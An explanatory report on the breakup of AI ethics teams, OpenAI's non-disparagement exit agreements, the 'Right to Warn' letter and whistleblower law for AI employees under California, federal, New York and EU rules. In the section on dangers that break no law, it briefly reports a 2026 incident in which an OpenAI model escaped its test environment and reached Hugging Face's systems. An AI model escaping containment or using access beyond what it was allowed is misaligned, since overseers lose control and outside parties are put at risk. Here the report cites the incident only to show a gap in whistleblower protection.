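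## Disbanded ethics teams and silence agreements, 2022–2024

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs at Google in disputes over what each had done. A company can also remove or silence internal critics without accusing them of anything, by breaking up their team or having them promise, as they leave, never to criticise it. Twitter, Microsoft and Meta broke up teams in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI used such agreements until the press found out about them in May 2024.

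### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, called META (unrelated to the company Meta), checked whether the platform's algorithms treated people unfairly. Its head, Rumman Chowdhury, had launched what Gizmodo described as the first bounty contest for finding bias in an algorithm. Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. The team knew he meant to eliminate it and rushed out months of research in the weeks before he took over, according to Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*. In early November, Twitter laid off about half of its 7,500 employees. The ethics team lost 17 of its 18 members, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Nelson (2023), in *Tech Firms are Laying Off Their AI Ethicists (Sigh)*.

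Musk defended the Twitter layoffs by writing that there was no choice "when the company is losing over $4M/day". Ortutay and O'Brien (2022), in *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs*, note that he gave no details of the losses. Heavy losses could explain why Twitter dismissed half its staff, but they don't explain why the ethics team lost 94% of its members while front-line moderators were the least affected group. Twitter also eliminated a team working on human rights and another working to make the site accessible to disabled people. Musk apparently regarded all this work as dispensable, whether or not the people doing it had raised objections. Nearly five months later, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI research.

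Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team had roughly 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its peak in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team, as part of cuts affecting 10,000 employees.

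Microsoft gave different reasons in private and in public. In a recording obtained by Platformer, John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the team after the October reorganisation that the pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high", and that this was why much of the team was moving. An employee asked him to reconsider, given the harm the company's products had done to society. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," he replied. He also assured them that the team was "evolving" and not going away, but Microsoft disbanded it five months later. In public, a spokesperson told Bove that Microsoft had spent years building responsible AI work into its engineering, and that hundreds of employees now did it. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules.

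Both reasons may be true. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year, so it had a strong motive to move quickly. Spreading ethics staff among product teams is also a reasonable way to organise them. But employees said the central team had worked out what the rules meant for particular products, which the rule-writers didn't do.

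One of the team's last pieces of work was a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that by typing an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, they could get images "almost impossible to differentiate" from the artist's own. The team proposed that Microsoft block the names of living artists and set up a marketplace to sell the work of artists whom users searched for. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it released the tool in several test countries. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements could be accurate if the company made other changes.

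In September 2022 Meta disbanded Responsible Innovation, a group of around two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, and told Bove that most of them had moved to product teams. In November 2023 it disbanded its separate Responsible AI team, which worked on preventing harm from the company's AI systems. Meta had laid off some of that team's members by then, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Reuters, citing a report in *The Information*, wrote that most of the remaining staff would join the generative AI team Meta had formed that February, as the company put more resources into generative AI products. The rest went to AI infrastructure, and Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company, Verdict reported.

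Amazon also laid off the ethical AI unit at its streaming service Twitch, where women and people of colour had complained that the recommendation algorithms were biased. The *Financial Times* reported that Google had cut an unspecified number of responsible AI jobs, but Google called the report inaccurate.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a cycle behind such cuts. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, executives gradually lose interest, and some of the staff speak out. The company then disbands the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The weakness of this account is that the teams at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta disappeared without anyone needing to speak out.

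For the same reason, former members would be unlikely to win a retaliation claim, which requires a protected act. In the recorded explanation, Montgomery came close to admitting that the ethicists were slowing the company down, but no law stops an employer from dissolving a team for that reason.

### What stops ethics staff and engineers

Whether ethicists do more good inside product teams or in a central group depends on what prevents them from changing products. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people about these obstacles. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. Their employers ranged from about 6,000 staff to hundreds of thousands. The researchers had approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of non-disclosure agreements or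 advice from company lawyers. Four of those who agreed to an interview refused to be recorded.

Few interviewees met open hostility. Colleagues on product teams usually said they were happy to help but then ran out of time. Managers set launch dates to satisfy investors, and the product manager decided whether there was time or money for a fairness test or a better dataset. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, by which point a serious objection meant missing the launch date. A former ethics worker whom the researchers call Morgan said that sometimes no vice president would defend the team when it got "in the way of somebody's product launch".

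Performance targets were the second obstacle. Companies judged teams on numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics staff had to show results in the same form. James, a doctoral student who interned at a company that depended on user engagement, was supposed to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. This standard is very demanding because a harm counts only after someone has measured its cost to the company. Engineers who wanted to help asked whether they had to reach a fairness score of 80% or 85%, and often there was no good answer.

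The third problem was reorganisation. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they depended on knowing the right engineers and managers, and each reshuffle broke up those relationships. James, an intern, had three different bosses in three months. Microsoft's October 2022 reorganisation probably made even the Ethics and Society staff who kept their jobs less effective, and they did say that their plans had become difficult to carry out.

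The interviews give some support to both ways of organising the work. Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, which is easier for someone who sits with the product team. But an embedded ethicist may also answer to the manager whose launch they might delay. Some ethics staff had learned to avoid naming the subject. Kate, who had worked for several companies, said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. The Microsoft memo likewise presented the copying of artists' work as a danger to Microsoft's brand. This approach can succeed when the ethical choice is also profitable, but it leaves an ethicist with few arguments when it isn't.

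Ali and colleagues concluded that whoever speaks up bears the personal risk. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one to discover a problem just before a launch and have to act as whistleblower. He realised there were "no protections in place for me". Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and cited Gebru. A protected contrarian role would address Dave's complaint directly, but would do less about launch dates and targets.

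Ordinary engineers face similar limits, and many have no ethics team to turn to. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people about their ethical concerns with software they were asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. Respondents had been programming for 17 years on average. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

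The engineers got results most easily when they reported a mistake that the company also wanted to correct. One found an error in safety simulations for construction cranes, which prompted a big investigation at a time when several accidents had made everyone nervous. The same engineer got nowhere when he objected to a feature that rounded off house locations, which could have led an insurer to wrongly refuse flood cover. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", for houses near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, because it amounted to asking the founders to shut the company down.

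Some of these cases fit Hirschman's point about the credible threat to leave. A hospital software engineer told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not risk patients' lives with a rushed update, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. But many respondents could not risk losing their jobs, because they had families to support or held work visas that required them to find another job quickly or leave the country. One interviewee, whose contract protected him from dismissal, recalled a director warning him that his career in the aid sector was pretty much over. Resignation did not always stop the project, since the company could hire someone else.

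Workplace culture had less predictable effects. Respondents said hostile managers discouraged complaints, but friendly ones did too, because people did not want to upset a boss they liked. One respondent found it easier to object when he worked remotely and cared less about his manager's opinion.

Neither study can show how common these experiences are. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer a survey about ethical concerns, and Widder and colleagues warn against generalising from their volunteers. The study by Ali and colleagues may instead underrepresent such experiences, because the people most tightly bound by contracts did not take part. Both groups nevertheless agree that their interviewees could usually recognise a problem but lacked the power to make anyone fix it.

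### Satrajit Chatterjee and Shane Jones

Satrajit Chatterjee's dispute with Google was about whether a scientific result was true. He was a senior engineering manager whose job included judging whether a research project called Morpheus could become a commercial product. Morpheus used reinforcement learning to arrange the components of a computer chip. In April 2020 Google researchers, including Jeff Dean, released a paper reporting that the method could produce layouts "superhuman or comparable" to those of human experts in under six hours. A version later appeared in *Nature*.

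In *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, Chatterjee (2023) alleges that his team's experiments that summer did not support this. The team concluded in internal slides that commercial tools were competitive with Morpheus. According to the complaint, the Morpheus researchers had adjusted their own system for each chip design but left competing tools on default settings, and the makers of those tools had not installed them. One tool failed to finish in more than a third of cases, and the researchers counted each of those runs as a win for Morpheus.

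Google was then discussing a cloud computing deal worth about $120 million with a chip design company. Chatterjee says he warned his superiors that the paper's claims could deceive that company and Alphabet's shareholders. Google dismissed him in March 2022. He says it did so after he announced that he would take the matter to Sundar Pichai and the board. In May, Google told *The New York Times* that it had thoroughly vetted the *Nature* paper and stood by its results, and that a later paper criticising them had not met its standards.

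Chatterjee sued under a California law that protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. An employee who tells a manager that a paper is bad science has little protection, but may have a claim if they say it will mislead investors or a business partner. In July 2023 a judge tentatively rejected Google's request to throw the case out, as BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. The judge was deciding whether the claims could go forward, not whether Google had committed fraud or retaliated. Chatterjee himself described his team's results as "decidedly mixed", so a jury could accept his experiments and still consider the paper overstated rather than fraudulent.

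Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, tested Copilot Designer in his own time and found that it could produce violent and sexualised images. The tool, like Bing Image Creator, used an OpenAI model to make pictures. Jones reported the problem inside Microsoft and later wrote about it publicly. He said the company's lawyers told him to delete a post addressed to OpenAI's board. In March 2024, while still employed at Microsoft, he wrote to its board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies. Jones did not need inside knowledge to make his point, because anyone with access to the tool could try the same prompts.

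### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

Researchers who test unreleased models are in a harder position than Jones, because the public cannot check what they have seen. OpenAI employees also had a large financial reason to keep quiet after they left.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which gave them a claim on the company's future profits. Employees earn equity gradually, as it vests, and normally keep the vested portion when they leave. OpenAI gave departing employees a document to sign in which they gave up legal claims and promised not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement agreement). They also had to keep the agreement's existence secret. Anyone who refused to sign within 60 days stood to lose their vested equity. In most severance deals, companies offer extra money in exchange for silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned.

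Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces his statement that he and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered its policy on silence agreements unethical and would not sign. The equity was worth about $1.7 million, he told *The New York Times*, and made up the vast majority of his net worth.

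Vox published the terms and some of the documents in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to vested equity. Kokotajlo found it concerning that leaders who had signed off on the policies claimed ignorance of them. OpenAI has said it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and it restored Kokotajlo's. But a threat like this works even if no one carries it out, because people who sign out of fear keep their equity.

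OpenAI withdrew the terms in emails whose wording varied. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received a message "releasing" him from the non-disparagement clause. William Saunders, a former safety researcher, quoted emails to later employees in which OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is a weaker commitment because an intention can change. Schlatter noticed that he was still barred from revealing that the agreement had existed, so he asked permission before telling anyone he had been released. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. She knew of exceptions where the company and the employee had each promised not to disparage the other, including the agreement with co-founder Ilya Sutskever. People who had signed before 2019 sometimes had to ask to be released.

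OpenAI also controlled when former employees could sell their equity, because it was a private company and they could sell only in sales it organised. CNBC reported that in at least two of these sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million each and current employees up to $10 million. The company's documents also let it buy back a former employee's equity at "fair market value" whenever it chose, and employees had signed tax forms giving the value of their grants as zero. Some asked whether OpenAI could therefore take their shares for nothing. The company replied that it had never done so, and later said it would not use equity to make people sign restrictive agreements.

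It is hard to tell how much criticism the agreement prevented. Beth Barnes, who founded the third-party evaluator METR, had signed it when she left OpenAI. She said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed reasonable factual criticism was allowed. She thought other things did more to keep researchers quiet. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already cover anything a person learned at work, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. Companies can also collaborate less with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. This mattered to Barnes professionally because METR needs AI companies to trust it with confidential information. She had sold her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest.

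### Aschenbrenner, Leike and Brundage

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. He had worked on its superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In a podcast interview that Zvi Mowshowitz summarises, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its models and technical secrets well enough from spies, particularly Chinese ones. He said he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and HR gave him a formal warning. According to him, when OpenAI dismissed him, someone told him that the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning".

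By his account, the leak was a safety document that he had sent about six months earlier to three outside researchers for comment, after removing confidential material. OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) by 2027 or 2028 as confidential, but he considered that information public. The company also said he had been unforthcoming during its investigation because he could not remember who he had sent the document to, and it objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders. He replied that dozens of former colleagues considered such conversations normal.

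OpenAI did not answer in detail. In July 2024 a spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. Zvi, writing before that statement, thought the leaking charge was at best a pretext. That is a fair reading if Aschenbrenner's account is complete, since the remark about the memo would be direct evidence of the motive. But nobody else has publicly confirmed the remark, and OpenAI may have had evidence about the document that it didn't release. Companies have good reason to be strict about leaks, and he did share an internal document. It is not public how OpenAI treated other employees who asked outsiders for comments on a draft.

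Aschenbrenner also left just before his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first equity vests. He says OpenAI offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Unlike Kokotajlo, he had not yet earned this equity. Zvi suspected that the company had chosen the date to gain leverage over him, but the timing alone does not prove it.

Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and Sutskever left the same week. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had come to put new products ahead of safety, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Aschenbrenner says that the promise helped recruit people and that OpenAI broke it. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do and said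 it was committed to doing it. OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its remaining members across other research groups, as Microsoft and Meta had done with theirs. Leike joined Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for artificial general intelligence, left that October, and OpenAI disbanded his team. His complaint, about publication review, was milder. He wrote that he accepted the need for some limits on what company researchers publish and had helped write OpenAI's policies, but that the limits had become too much for him. He said so many people now checked what the company published that he found it hard to write about all the subjects he considered important. Unlike Gebru, Brundage was not ordered to retract a particular paper, but the accumulated checking led him to leave.

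### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, a few weeks after Leike resigned, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter lists 13 signatories, though some accounts give a different number. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Jacob Hilton. The other two were Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who had left it. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

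The signatories argued that whistleblower law mostly covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
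3. The company will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains that each of the four principles covers a different kind of information. The first covers opinions and facts that are already public. The second would let a few trusted bodies see confidential material. The third would let employees tell the public about internal matters that a competitor could not use, for example that a company does not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. The fourth covers everything relevant to a concern, including trade secrets, but only as a last resort.

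The fourth caused the argument. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections must exist in some form but called the letter a serious error. He thought it would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", when confidential information from a leading AI company could itself be dangerous. He also said that employees had always been free to discuss AI risks in public, with company leaders' support, because everyone trusted them to keep secrets. He argued that if safety researchers reserved the right to break that trust, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the researchers would know less and have less influence.

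Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who did not sign the letter, answered the practical point from experience. She said colleagues asked for her ethical opinion before launches, knowing it might delay or stop them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. However, she was describing objections made inside the company. Achiam feared that colleagues would hold back if such objections might later appear in a newspaper, and her example doesn't show whether they would.

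The signatories replied that the right would be narrower than Achiam suggested. Hilton stressed that they wanted protection for responsible disclosure. An employee who found that OpenAI had broken one of its safety commitments had no one to turn to except OpenAI. Saunders said the principles would not protect, for example, someone who posted a rant revealing intellectual property without first trying the anonymous process. In his example of proper use, an employee reports a concern, hears nothing within the 30 days the company promised to respond in, and then goes to a reporter, disclosing as little confidential information as possible.

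This answers much of the objection where a company has a working process. Where there is none, the signatories wanted employees to "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public", and each employee would have to judge alone what was safe to reveal. That gives companies a reason to set up a process quickly, which the signatories also wanted. The letter leaves open who decides whether a process has failed, and an employee who disagrees with its answer may think it has when the company does not. Zvi supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He preferred that employees break confidentiality only in extreme cases and accept the consequences, as Kokotajlo had accepted the loss of his equity without revealing any secrets.

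Platformer instead criticized the signatories for offering few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in *The New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories could answer that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. Readers could not tell whether they were withholding serious evidence or had little more to reveal. Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and had signed because he thought the right to warn was itself important.

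OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also had an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns. Whether a hotline meets part of the second principle depends on who answers it. Saunders's example of a bad hotline is one that goes to a single board member, who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing complaint quiet.

### The complaint to the SEC

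In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates financial markets, about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the contracts required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to government whistleblower rewards. They asked the SEC to investigate and fine OpenAI.

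This was a more serious legal accusation than the one over exit papers. Companies can often negotiate limits on public criticism with departing employees, but SEC rules forbid them to obstruct anyone who wants to report possible violations to the agency. A contract can break those rules even if the company never enforces it, so OpenAI's defence that it had never taken anyone's equity would not have helped. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make disclosures covered by law, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

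Altman wrote in August that OpenAI had cancelled those terms for current and former employees in May, along with the provisions that let it take back vested equity. The company later published its internal policy on raising concerns. These changes met most of the letter's first principle. However, OpenAI did not promise to tolerate employees publishing confidential information if its own process failed. Employees also remained bound by ordinary confidentiality agreements, which Barnes had put first among the reasons researchers keep quiet.

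## Whistleblower law for AI employees, 2024–2026

OpenAI met only part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for, and a company can withdraw a promise. Legislators have since tried to write some of the protections the signatories sought into law. California passed a law in 2025 that covers a small group of safety staff, and a broader federal bill has been before Congress since May of that year.

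### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. Congress has added protections one industry at a time, usually after a disaster. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, cite as examples the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the fraud at the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 financial crisis. An AI employee can use these laws only if the warning concerns the kind of wrongdoing they cover, such as deceiving investors. A separate federal law protects people who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a rule, but it covers only government employees.

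Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an incident from 2026. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them, because they might have struggled to name a law that the company was about to break. Most state laws have the same limit, though New York's does not.

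### California Labor Code section 1102.5

Many leading AI companies are based in California, so a dismissed employee's lawyer will probably look first at section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. Satrajit Chatterjee relied on it in *Chatterjee v. Google, Inc* (2023). The section, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026), lets an employee take information to a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a breach of a statute, rule or regulation.

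This protection applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so a company cannot defeat an internal reviewer's claim by arguing that finding faults was their job. The law is less helpful about what reviewers may report. *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from California State University, Dominguez Hills, lists breaches of the law and unsafe working conditions, but the latter only where they affect employees' own safety or health. That provision does not protect a tester who thinks a lawful product will hurt the public.

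Section 1102.5 is much easier on employees once they get past this first step. Jane, the saleswoman in the EEOC's example, had to meet the but-for test. In California she would only have to show that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The store would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

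California adopted this rule in 2003, but some courts kept requiring employees to prove pretext. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, reported that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a shop. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor sales. A federal judge rejected his claim because he could not show that this reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) that he did not have to show this.

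### SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents.

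*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) protects only a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes a tester who checks whether a model can help with biological weapons, but probably not an engineer who comes across the same ability while improving a search feature. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

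A covered employee can report either of two things. The first is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
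- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of users to harm themselves in separate conversations would therefore not count. Risks from the federal government's lawful activities would not count either, which could exclude many warnings about military use.

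Employees can also report breaches of SB 53 itself. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and they may not make materially misleading statements about such risks. If a company promises certain safeguards before release in its framework and managers skip them, the company has broken the law. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees outside safety roles to report such breaches under section 1102.5, so here the engineer on the search feature is protected too. This may help more people than the clauses written for safety staff. But it depends on how much the company promised, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

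A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The last category is narrower than in section 1102.5, which covers reports to any colleague with that authority, so a company lawyer who does no safety work might not qualify. Developers also cannot use contracts to prevent these disclosures, which makes an exit agreement like OpenAI's former one unenforceable against a report to the attorney general.

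Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send whoever reports monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those accused in them. This addresses part of William Saunders's worry about a hotline that goes to a single board member. But the company still runs the channel and investigates itself, whereas the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted anonymous reports to also reach regulators and an independent organisation. Luskin (2025) criticised the law overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomed the secure channel and the requirement that companies tell employees their rights.

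An employee who sues under SB 53 has the same standard of proof as in *Lawson* and can recover lawyers' fees. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other safety staff. The order stays in force during an appeal. For someone whose knowledge of an unreleased model goes out of date within months, a quick order may matter more than compensation years later. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million cover failures to publish, report or follow the framework, but not retaliation.

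### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect many more people. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any company that pays people for work, whatever the size of its models.

Under the bill, workers could report any breach of federal law connected with AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider this second category the bill's defining feature, because it requires neither a breach of the law nor 50 casualties. But a tester who has just discovered a danger may have no failure to report, since the company has not yet had time to respond. A court could read the clause broadly enough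 to cover the tester's report, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal the most advanced AI technology. If it had been in force in 2024, it would probably have protected Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about spies. It would not have protected the safety document he sent to three outside researchers, because it covers only disclosures to regulators, law enforcement agencies, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with power to act.

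A dismissed worker would first complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. A successful worker would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. Companies could not require private arbitration by contract. The bill allows up to six years for a court action, but workers could miss the deadline for the initial complaint, which follows the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law that normally allows only 90 days.

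The U.S. Senate received the bill on 15 May 2025 and referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to Senate records. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. The committee had taken no action by early June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. If both chambers don't pass Grassley's original bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

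Another proposal would cover AI companies through consumer protection law. On 9 October 2026, three House members introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026). Shane Jones had written to the commission about Microsoft's image generator.

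### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects employees of private companies who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The state's RAISE Act, its counterpart to SB 53, appears to add no employee protections of its own. AI safety testers may therefore be better protected in New York than in California when they report a danger that is serious but not catastrophic.

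The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 mostly covers breaches of EU law, including the AI Act. It treats publication differently from the American laws, allowing an employee to go to the press if the authorities received a report and failed to act in time, or if there is reason to believe the public faces imminent or manifest danger. Once an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm such as dismissal, the employer must prove it had a proper reason. In November 2025 the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened an online tool for confidential and anonymous reports. The Directive works through the national laws of member states, so it would do little for a tester employed in California.

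### One warning, five recipients

Suppose a safety tester at a large frontier AI developer in California finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, and believes the safeguards will fail. Separately, the tester finds that a language model rates identical job applications lower when the applicant's name suggests they are Black. The tester considers taking each warning to a manager, the board, the state attorney general, a third-party evaluator or a newspaper. "If unlawful" in the table means the law protects the tester only if they reasonably believe the company is breaking a law. Under the federal bill, it must be a federal law.

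| Recipient | Weapon: section 1102.5 | Weapon: SB 53 | Weapon: federal bill | Bias: section 1102.5 | Bias: SB 53 | Bias: federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | If unlawful | Yes | Yes | If unlawful | No | If unlawful |
| Board | If unlawful | Probably | Probably | If unlawful | No | If unlawful |
| State attorney general | If unlawful | Yes | Probably | If unlawful | No | If unlawful |
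| Third-party evaluator | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Newspaper | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The answers for the board are uncertain because none of these laws names directors, although directors have authority over everyone in the company. The federal bill's answers about the weapon assume that the company has already failed to respond properly.

Legal protection for the bias warning depends largely on how the company uses the model. If it sells the model to employers to screen applicants, the tester could reasonably suspect a breach of discrimination law, and section 1102.5 would apply. If people use the model only to write poems and emails, the tester may not be able to name a law that the bias breaks. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, with detailed rules on biased data for hiring systems. A tester in Dublin who warned about the weapon would have a better case, since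 the Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. In an emergency, EU law might even protect that tester for going to a newspaper.

The law does not protect a tester who reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, although METR may be better able to assess a biological weapons test than a state attorney general's staff. In a comment quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, confirmed that existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government or speak up inside the company, but does not protect disclosures to private third parties or the press. Bullock thought that disclosures to outside safety organisations probably should not be protected. The tester could still contact an evaluator with the company's permission, but the company could withdraw that permission.

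### The concerns raised at Google in 2020

SB 53 and the federal bill would not have covered the criticisms in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" even if they had been in force in 2020. No company had yet trained a model large enough for SB 53 to apply, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include energy use or unrepresentative training data. The warning that extremists could use language models to fill message boards comes closer to the dangers to public safety that the federal bill covers. But "Stochastic Parrots" discussed large models in general, so it would be hard to call this a specific danger to which Google had failed to respond.

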